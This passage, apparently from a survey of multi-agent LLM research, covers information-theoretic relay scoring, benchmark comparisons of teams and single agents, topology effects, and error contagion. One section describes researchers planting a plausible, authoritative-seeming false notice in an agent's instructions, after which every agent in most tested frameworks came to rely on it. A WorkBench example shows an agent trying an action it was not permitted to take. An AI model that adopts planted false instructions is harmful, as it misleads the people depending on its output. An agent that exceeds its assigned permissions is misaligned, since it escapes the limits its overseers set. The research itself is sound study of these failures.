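Yu and colleagues score a relay with the information bottleneck, the method that Wang and colleagues used to shorten learned messages. Let X be the next worker's subtask and Y the result it should produce. The score, where lower is better, is

I(M; m) − β × I(m; Y | X).

The first term is the amount of context that the relay keeps. The second is what the relay adds to the next worker's knowledge of Y, weighted by β. The gain from using a relay follows in three steps:

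1. A single agent keeps everything, so m = M and its score is H(M) − β × I(M; Y | X).
2. Subtracting the team's score from this gives [H(M) − I(M; m)] − β × [I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)].
3. The first bracket equals H(M | m), the context that the relay removed. The second is the task-relevant information that it lost, written Δ.

The result is

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ.

Yu and colleagues assume that β is larger for more capable models. Irrelevant text makes a weak model perform worse, so removing it helps. A strong model can find what it needs in a long record, so shortening the record helps it less and a missing fact hurts it more.

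Suppose the log agent from the online shop has collected 12 independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds, and the metric agent needs four of them to choose among 16 repairs. The table shows the gain in bits for three possible relays.

| Relay | Context removed | Needed information lost | Gain, β = 1 | Gain, β = 3 | Gain, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four needed facts | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
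| Two needed facts and two others | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Nothing | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 | −8 |

The second relay helps when β is below 4 and hurts when it is above 4. The needed information that a relay loses is part of the context it removes, so Δ can't exceed H(M | m), and the relay's effect can change sign only at a β above 1.

The formula gives odd results when β is small. At β = 1, sending nothing scores as well as sending exactly the needed facts, and at β = 0.5 it scores better, with a gain of 10 bits compared with 8. But a real metric agent that received nothing would have to guess among 16 repairs, so the formula is plausible only if β is well above 1, even for weak models. The formula also covers only one handover, so a relay that suits the next worker may omit something that a later one needs.

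### Eighteen comparisons

To test the formula, Yu and colleagues compared three conditions with the same limit on the total number of steps:

- A plain agent receives the whole task and works in a single context.
- A stepwise agent also has a single context, but it follows the sequence of subtasks that the planner made for the team.
- The team follows the same sequence, with a separate worker for each subtask and relays where workers need them.

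The experiments used two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one from 2026, Qwen3.5-27B. The tasks differ in how much a relay has to contain. In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, one worker finds an object and the next needs to know little more than where it is. In WideSearch, three workers look up separate parts of a table on the web. In WebShop, one worker searches for products and another chooses which to buy. In WorkBench, one worker looks things up in office software and another writes the emails or calendar entries, which requires exact dates and addresses.

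In TravelPlanner, agents write an itinerary, which is graded on two measures. Common-sense checks apply to separate parts of the trip, such as whether the meals and hotels are valid, while hard constraints, such as the budget, depend on the whole plan. Each of the other benchmarks has one measure, so three models give 18 comparisons in total. The table shows the team's score minus the stepwise agent's, in points out of 100.

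| Task | Relay needed | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Short | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch | None | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | Short | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop | Detailed | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| WorkBench | Very detailed | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Detailed | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

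All nine gains occur where a short summary is enough, and all five losses occur where details matter. The strongest model never gained more than 2.8 points, and it lost 23.3 points on TravelPlanner's hard constraints, which the team satisfied in 46 of 180 itineraries, compared with 88 for the stepwise agent. Some of the other differences are tiny, such as the weakest model's loss on WorkBench, which comes from one task in 210.

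Yu and colleagues also removed needed facts from the relays without changing the division of work. In ALFWorld, they took out the object's location and condition. Success fell from 54.5% to 53.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 55.2% to 53.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5% to 84.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. For each of the two weaker models, the difference is two tasks out of 134. In WebShop, relays that contained only product names lowered success from 30.3% to 22.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 45.0% to 44.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. The direction of these changes fits the formula, but most of them are small for facts that the next worker supposedly needs.

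### What else differed from the single agent

The stepwise agent is a weak baseline in some tasks. On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 67.9% of the time both as a plain agent and as a team, but 48.5% of the time as a stepwise agent. Following the planner's subtasks in one context lowered its success rate by 19.4 percentage points, and splitting the context between workers only recovered that loss. The two stronger models did better as plain agents than as teams. Across all 18 comparisons, the team beat the plain agent ten times, tied once and lost seven times.

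The prompts in that ALFWorld comparison contained worked examples. Without them, the Qwen2.5-7B team scored 54.5% and the plain agent 36.6%, so short relays did help a weak model that had no examples.

The large loss in TravelPlanner may have little to do with compression. Yu and colleagues' planner didn't give the budget to the team's workers and reserved it for the final assembly of the plan, while the stepwise agent could see it throughout. In one example, the Qwen3.5-27B team planned a $1,599 trip for a traveller who had $1,400 for three days in Tucson. The team's relays could not have dropped the budget limit, because its workers never received it.

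A WorkBench example involves different problems. On Thursday 30 November, an agent had to create a task due "next Friday", which the answer key takes to be 8 December. GPT-4o-mini's reader worked out the right date and tried to create the task itself. The system refused because only the writer could create tasks, and the reader then reported that no action was possible. Qwen3.5-27B's reader put 1 December in its relay, and the writer copied that date because it had been told to trust the relay. Both relays had room for the correct date. Including the original wording and the current date might have let Qwen's writer notice the mistake, so the Qwen failure partly fits the theory.

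The formula is hard to test with these results because Yu and colleagues did not measure β, and they judged from each task's structure how detailed its relays would have to be. If β rises with capability and relays stay equally good, the gain should fall from the weakest model to the strongest. However, the middle model lost the most in WorkBench and gained the most on both measures in TravelPlanner, possibly because each model wrote the relays as well as reading them, and a stronger writer may lose less information. Giving all three models identical relays would separate the effect of β from that of relay quality.

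In controlled tasks, researchers can calculate exactly how much information a message loses. Chu and Shen did so for pairs of agents that each saw a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code. The code bits were useful only in combination, but the agents reported only probabilities, so some of that information was lost. Across nine settings, Qwen3.5-27B's extra prediction error matched the calculated loss to within 0.03 bits. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more because it also made mistakes in estimating probabilities and reading the evidence. The calculated loss can thus predict performance when the model makes few errors of its own.

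### Looking up what a relay left out

Removing the object's location from an ALFWorld relay may have had little effect because the next worker could search the house again. The missing fact would then slow the worker down without making the task impossible, a distinction the gain formula doesn't include.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, judge reports by how much checking they leave for a coordinator who can return to the source records. Suppose two service providers each have one free appointment slot, numbered from 00 to 99, and the coordinator needs to know whether the two slots are the same. Each provider's agent may report one digit. The coordinator can then ask whether a particular provider has a particular slot free.

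If both agents report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need to make ten checks. If one agent reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot fits both reports. The coordinator then needs at most two checks, one for each provider, even though every report in both cases is accurate and carries 3.3 bits.

The most useful report for an immediate decision may be a poor guide to later reading. In another of Ao and colleagues' examples, a service centre can handle 11 of 12 appointments and needs an outside provider for the twelfth. A report that a particular provider is free completes the plan at once, whereas a report that some provider is free only shows the coordinator which record to open. Ao and colleagues prove that choosing reports only by how often they settle a plan immediately can lead to arbitrarily more later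 reading than necessary.

### When a short note beats the full record

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured the benefit and the loss separately, then used them to predict when a team would win. The task was to track an account's balance through up to 100 transactions. Some transactions reversed an earlier one identified only by its number, so a worker had to know the earlier amount.

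The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A single agent worked through all the account's transactions in one growing conversation. In the team, each worker handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance and the details that later workers might need. The single agent erred more often as its context grew, getting 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens and 71% with more than 36,000.

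To measure the loss from a handover, Anchan and Sen ran 12 transactions and then had the model do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The model made errors on 2.0% of steps when working from the note, compared with 5.2% in the same conversation. The shorter context more than accounted for this improvement. After adjusting for context length, they estimated that each handover itself lowered the chance of success by about 3.5%, although the margin of error includes zero.

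They calculated from these measurements that the team should do better from about ten transactions onwards. The table shows the percentage of accounts in which every graded step was correct and every note passed on the balance unchanged.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
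| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The predictions came from measurements separate from the team's results on these accounts, but Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after they had run everything. They tested no accounts with fewer than 20 transactions, so they haven't checked the predicted crossing point.

Their theory also suggests how much work each agent should do. They measure losses as −ln(probability of success), because these add up over steps. Suppose each handover adds a loss h, each step adds k tokens to the context, and each token raises the loss per step by λ. For a long task, the best number of steps per worker is about

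√(2h / λk).

With the measured values, this gives 4.8 transactions, close to the five they had already chosen. Workers should take on more steps if handovers lose a lot of information, and fewer if long contexts cause many errors. This tradeoff also fits Yu and colleagues' finding that stronger models gain less from relays, provided those models cope better with long contexts. A single agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context every few steps and continuing from its own notes.

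He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, found a similar benefit with documents. Small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters summarised long patient records, and GPT-4o answered questions from the summaries. GPT-4o scored 4 percentage points higher than when it read the full records. On financial reports, it kept 97% of its full-document accuracy. The summarising models knew the question in advance, which makes it easier to decide what to keep.

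The model that wrote the summary affected accuracy more than the model that read it. On the patient records, replacing a summariser of about 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the reading model from 70 billion parameters to 405 billion raised it by no more than 12%.

He and colleagues also estimated how much information a summary z keeps about its document x. They divided the probability that a model would write z from x by the average probability that it would write z from each of the N documents, then took the logarithm. The average of these logarithms can't exceed log N, so with 20 documents the maximum is 4.3 bits. A summary can reach the maximum just by identifying the patient. The estimate predicted accuracy well in their tests, but it doesn't measure Δ, because a summary that identifies the patient may still omit the blood test that the reader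 needs.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Teams often use more computation than the single agents they are compared with. In Anchan and Sen's shortest test, the team wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes, but in the longest test the totals were about equal. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave the team and the single agent the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer.

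Tran and Kiela make a theoretical argument similar to Pynadath and Tambe's, that an ideal reader of the full context can never do worse than a reader who sees only the relayed messages. They tested this on questions that require several linked facts, using four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. The table shows average accuracy for a single agent and two kinds of team. In the relay team, workers solved steps in order and passed on their results. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other's answers.

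| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Relay team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent did worst with 100 tokens, which were too few for useful reasoning. With larger budgets, it beat the relay team and at least matched the debate team on average. The budgets were only approximately equal for the Gemini models, because their interface doesn't report exactly how many thinking tokens the models use.

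These questions are short, so a relay has little irrelevant text to remove. Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that Qwen3 received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the relay team was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the relay team ahead. Relays therefore seem to help when a model can no longer use its context properly, which extra length alone may not cause.

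### Relays without text

An agent can pass another agent its key-value cache instead of a written summary. The cache stores the lists of numbers that a language model calculates for each token it reads, so that it needn't calculate them again. As *Beyond tokens* describes, the second agent then continues as though it had read the first agent's context itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the two agents' caches at each layer of the network and renumbers the positions. Its experiments use the same model for both agents, because the numbers in a cache are generally usable only by the model that produced them.

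Passing on the whole cache is close to the unlimited relay in Yu and colleagues' proof. It loses almost no information but doesn't shorten the next agent's context, so by their formula the gain should be near zero.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether receivers use what a cache contains. In one task, only the sender saw a list of four made-up names and their code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With the cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it scored 23% to 25%, about chance.

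The next tests used standard mathematics and science questions, which the receiver could also see. Swapping in the cache from a different question changed the Qwen3 models' accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points, the average improvement reported for LatentMAS, the system being tested. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. As with the trained teams, a test that only blanked the channel would have made the message seem more useful than it was.

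## Team structures compared: hubs, chains and full connection

A relay passes work along one edge of the message graph. Designers of larger teams must also choose which edges to include. Two recent studies varied this choice on practical tasks such as financial analysis and software engineering, and both cast doubt on the 2024 idea that larger networks of agents generally do better.

### The case for larger networks

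*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) introduced MacNet, which arranges copies of GPT-3.5 in a graph without loops. An agent at each node writes a draft, and an agent on each edge criticises the draft that passes along it. A fully connected network of 64 nodes has 2,016 edges and therefore 2,080 agents. Agents pass on only the latest draft, not the conversation that produced it, so the amount of text the last agent must read grows linearly with the number of nodes instead of quadratically.

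As networks grew from 1 node to 64, average quality on four benchmarks rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. The researchers recommended about 16 nodes. More links did not always help. In small networks, random links scored 0.65 on average, compared with 0.63 for full connection, and took about half the time.

Some of the improvement may come from longer output, since drafts from 16 nodes were 7.5 times as long as drafts from one and some of the quality measures favour length. The averages also combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. A chain of agents scored 66% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 35% for a single prompted model, but on short programming tasks the chain scored 37% and the single model 61%.

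### Three workers, four structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, which gives 260 configurations. The standard team has three workers:

- In an independent team, each worker sends its result to a collector, which joins the results together without comparing them. There are three one-way links.
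- In a centralized team, a hub hands out subtasks, checks the results and can send the workers back for more, in up to five rounds. There are three two-way links.
- In a decentralized team, every worker can write to every other, in three rounds of debate. This also takes three two-way links.
- A hybrid team has a hub and some links between workers, so it has four to six two-way links.

With ten workers, the first two structures would have 10 links each, a decentralized team 45, and a hybrid team up to 55. At the size tested, a hub team and a fully connected team have the same number of links, so the main results provide little evidence about how full connection works in a large team.

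All the agents had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also report giving every structure the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so messages would leave fewer tokens for the task. Their other figures make the equal budget doubtful. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the workers could take a total of 27 in a decentralized team and 45 in a centralized one. Judging by the published successes per 1,000 tokens, teams used 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from extra computation.

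### Gains on financial analysis, losses on planning

The table shows each team's success rate relative to the single agent's, averaged over models.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | Small gain |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
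| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

These are relative changes, so the largest gain, 80.8%, is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the largest loss, 70.0%, is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The command-line and software results are the least certain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

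Financial analysis is easy to divide among workers, since one can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study its operations. The independent team, whose workers did not communicate with each other, still gained 57%, about 70% of the best team's gain.

The planning tasks involve making objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one worker to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and everyone could see the inventory, so the first two workers had nothing useful to report. Unlike the teams in HiddenBench or Silo-Bench, this team had no private information to share, so its messages only used up the budget.

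Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that teams help less when the single agent is already good. They put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. In the command-line and software tasks, this rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether any team would beat the single agent. But the test favours the rule, because each score is based on 20 tasks and the best of four teams will often beat a low-scoring agent by luck. The averages in the table also include exceptions on both sides of the 45% threshold. Decentralized teams improved on a 62.9% baseline in office tasks, and three of the four structures fell short of a 34.4% baseline in command-line tasks.

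The researchers also mixed strong and weak models in web research teams. Centralized teams did slightly better with strong workers and a weak hub than with weak workers and a strong hub, scoring 21% versus 19% with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and 42% versus 37% with two Claude models. In the colouring task, however, strong agents helped most at the hubs. The results may differ because workers do most of the searching in web research.

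### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues use two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A = E(team) / E(single agent).

In sequential planning, the independent team failed 83.0% of the time and the single agent 43.2%, so A, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is 1.9. In financial analysis, the centralized team failed less often than the single agent, with an A of 0.57. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3 for A.

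The better-known figures come from the trace-level measure, which is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 17.2 for independent teams. The measure is supposed to capture the extra work that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in each run's logs but give no formula, so other researchers cannot recalculate it from the paper.

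The 17-fold figure can't mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers, since the single agent failed 53% of the time overall. A measure of coordination failures also shouldn't be highest in teams that don't coordinate, which makes the result strange. Kim and colleagues' classification of errors found no coordination failures in independent teams and the most, 12.4%, in hybrid ones.

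Their error counts give clearer evidence that a hub can help. Agents in independent teams left out previously established information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% in decentralized teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. However, the independent team's collector did not try to catch mistakes. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a simple majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Comparing the answers might therefore provide some of a hub's benefit without sending any messages back to the workers.

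### Can a formula choose the structure?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 parameters to predict success rates. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination such as error amplification. Its cross-validated R² on configurations left out of the fitting was 0.373, where 1 would mean perfect predictions and 0 would mean predictions no better than always guessing the average success rate.

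Most of that accuracy has little to do with coordination. A four-parameter version using only ability, tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The difference of 0.013 is much smaller than the standard deviation between test groups, which was 0.170. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own. Each structure has a single error amplification value across all benchmarks, so the regression has only five values and can't separate the effect of error amplification from other differences between the structures.

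The regression was better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on ability alone and 20% for random choice. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks used to fit the regression, and success rates were hard to predict on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

The formula also failed to predict the best structure for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For web research, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, at 56%. They actually scored 39% to 44%, while the best centralized or decentralized team scored 48% to 50%. Single agents scored 34% to 45%, so the right structure still helped these models.

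### Following a marked fact through five graphs

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tracks marked facts through a team of agents to find where they disappear, which success rates don't show. Its 900 tasks cover software engineering, data engineering and computer systems operations, with teams of two to six agents. The benchmark tests whether facts get lost, whether false beliefs spread, whether agents keep to their instructions under pressure, and whether private details leak from one task into the next.

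The tasks are divided equally among five message graphs. In a chain, each agent writes to the next. In a branching tree, work spreads from one agent to several. In a merging graph, several agents write to one that combines their work. The other two are full connection and a mixed group of graphs with loops.

The tracer test works as follows:

1. The first agent's prompt contains a distinctive label attached to a requirement, such as a rule about how long to keep data.
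2. Each agent gets a layer number. An agent that receives no messages is in layer 0, and any other agent is one layer below the lowest of those that write to it.
3. After the run, a program searches each agent's output for the exact label.
4. The score is the deepest layer where the label appears, divided by the deepest layer in the graph.

In a chain of five agents, the layers are numbered 0 to 4, so if the label last appears in the third agent's output, the score is 2/4, or 50%. The table shows average scores.

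| Model | Chain | Tree | Merging | Graphs with loops | Full connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 91% | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 76% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76% | 77% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 49% | 21% | 90% | 100% |

The perfect scores for full connection are partly a result of the test, because the label can reach any agent in one step and only one agent in the deepest layer has to repeat it. The layer rule also has no clear meaning when messages loop. Comparing chains, trees and merging graphs is therefore more informative.

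The graph accounted for 7% of the variation in scores for Qwen, 15% for Gemini, 23% for GPT-4.1 mini and 40% for Llama. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that better models can't replace a good structure. In their results, structure mattered least for Qwen, which lost the fewest facts and did better in merging graphs than GPT-4.1 mini did in chains. The researchers wrote each task for a particular graph to keep the tasks realistic, so differences between tasks may explain part of the effect.

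### Why merging loses facts

Merging graphs lost more facts at each step than chains did, whichever model the agents used. When one agent's output contained the label, the next agent in a chain dropped it 3% of the time with Qwen, 8% with Gemini, 16% with GPT-4.1 mini and 40% with Llama. In merging graphs, the rates were 16%, 27%, 33% and 65%, respectively.

Mazumder and colleagues examined all 90 runs in which a merging graph scored below 100%. In 47 of them, the label reached the merging agent but did not appear in its output. In 22, it disappeared earlier, almost always because the first agent never wrote it down. In the other 21, a later agent dropped it.

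In one of the 47, a GPT-4.1 mini agent combined three colleagues' plans for a data system. One plan required the team to keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The combined plan covered servers and processing speed but included neither requirement. It looked complete, so someone checking only the final document could easily have missed the omission.

Searching for exact labels may exaggerate the losses, because an agent can keep a rule but drop its label. Mazumder and colleagues checked that none of the 47 outputs contained even one word of the label, but the outputs could still have described the rule in other words.

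The MacNet study found a similar problem two years earlier. Reversing the edges of a branching network, so that drafts merged instead of spreading out, often lowered quality substantially. Kim and colleagues' hubs also merge several inputs, but they left out less information than independent teams. This may be because a hub can question its workers over several rounds, while an agent in a merging graph has no link back to the agents that feed it.

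### The same edges carry mistakes

Edges carry errors as well as facts. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) explains that communication makes agents' failures dependent on one another, because an agent may adopt a teammate's mistake. If the second and third workers in the voting example copied the first, their vote would be right only 80% of the time.

AgentCollabBench tests how false beliefs spread by giving one agent a false statement at the start and having a language model judge which replies rely on it. With all four models, the falsehood spread least in merging graphs, which were the worst for tracers. With GPT-4.1 mini, 7% of replies in merging graphs relied on the falsehood, compared with 19% in chains and 23% with full connection. The differences between graphs were statistically significant only for Llama, so this is weak evidence on its own.

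Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of an error much like the spread of a disease. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently relies on the error. In the next round, this becomes

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product Π runs over every agent j that writes to agent i. The first term covers an agent that already relies on the error and drops it with probability δ. The second covers an agent that does not yet rely on it and adopts it with probability β from each teammate who does. If β is 0.37, the shop's metric agent adopts an error 37% of the time when one colleague reports it and 60% of the time when both do.

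When few agents rely on the error, it tends to grow if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the message graph, which rises with the density of links. In a team of four, ρ is 3 for full connection and about 1.7 for a hub with three workers. The condition is misleading for a chain in which messages only go forward. Its ρ is 0, but the error reached 92% of agents in Xie and colleagues' runs with a chain, because each agent only has to pass it on once.

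In the model fitted to the experiments, β was 0.92 for chains, 0.67 for hubs and 0.37 for full connection, so an error was more likely to cross any one link when the receiver had fewer other inputs. AgentCollabBench found the same pattern with true facts, which survived a step in a chain more often than a step in a merging graph.

### Errors that start at the hub

Xie and colleagues also planted an error in six widely used systems for building agent teams. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six systems, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

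In two systems with a hub, an error that began at the hub reached all the agents. An error that began with a worker reached 15.9% of them in one system and 9.7% in the other, because it could spread only if the hub accepted it.

The notice was unusually convincing because it was planted in an agent's instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result in most settings, though in one setting it did in 46.7% of runs. The 100% figures therefore apply to errors that appear authoritative, and everyday mistakes probably spread less.

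Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to correct over time. Their evidence is that corrections at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, while corrections at step 6 came after 3.9. But these figures measure how late the correction came, not how difficult it was, because contaminated work accumulates until someone intervenes.

A hub that blocks workers' mistakes may also block their private facts. Suppose only the log agent reports an expired certificate. The hub can't tell from the message whether this is a real finding or a misreading, because only one worker would mention it in either case. If the hub ignores claims that no other worker supports, it will stop many errors but also lose the information that made a team necessary. Mazumder and colleagues suggest having merging agents repeat every requirement they receive, which would preserve errors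 as well as facts. A hub that can open the log and check the claim doesn't have to choose between losing facts and passing on errors.

How errors spread depends on the graph and also on how agents treat what they receive, which differs from agent to agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to faulty inputs, then combined these measurements to predict how errors would affect the final answer. Across six team workflows and three Qwen models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly.
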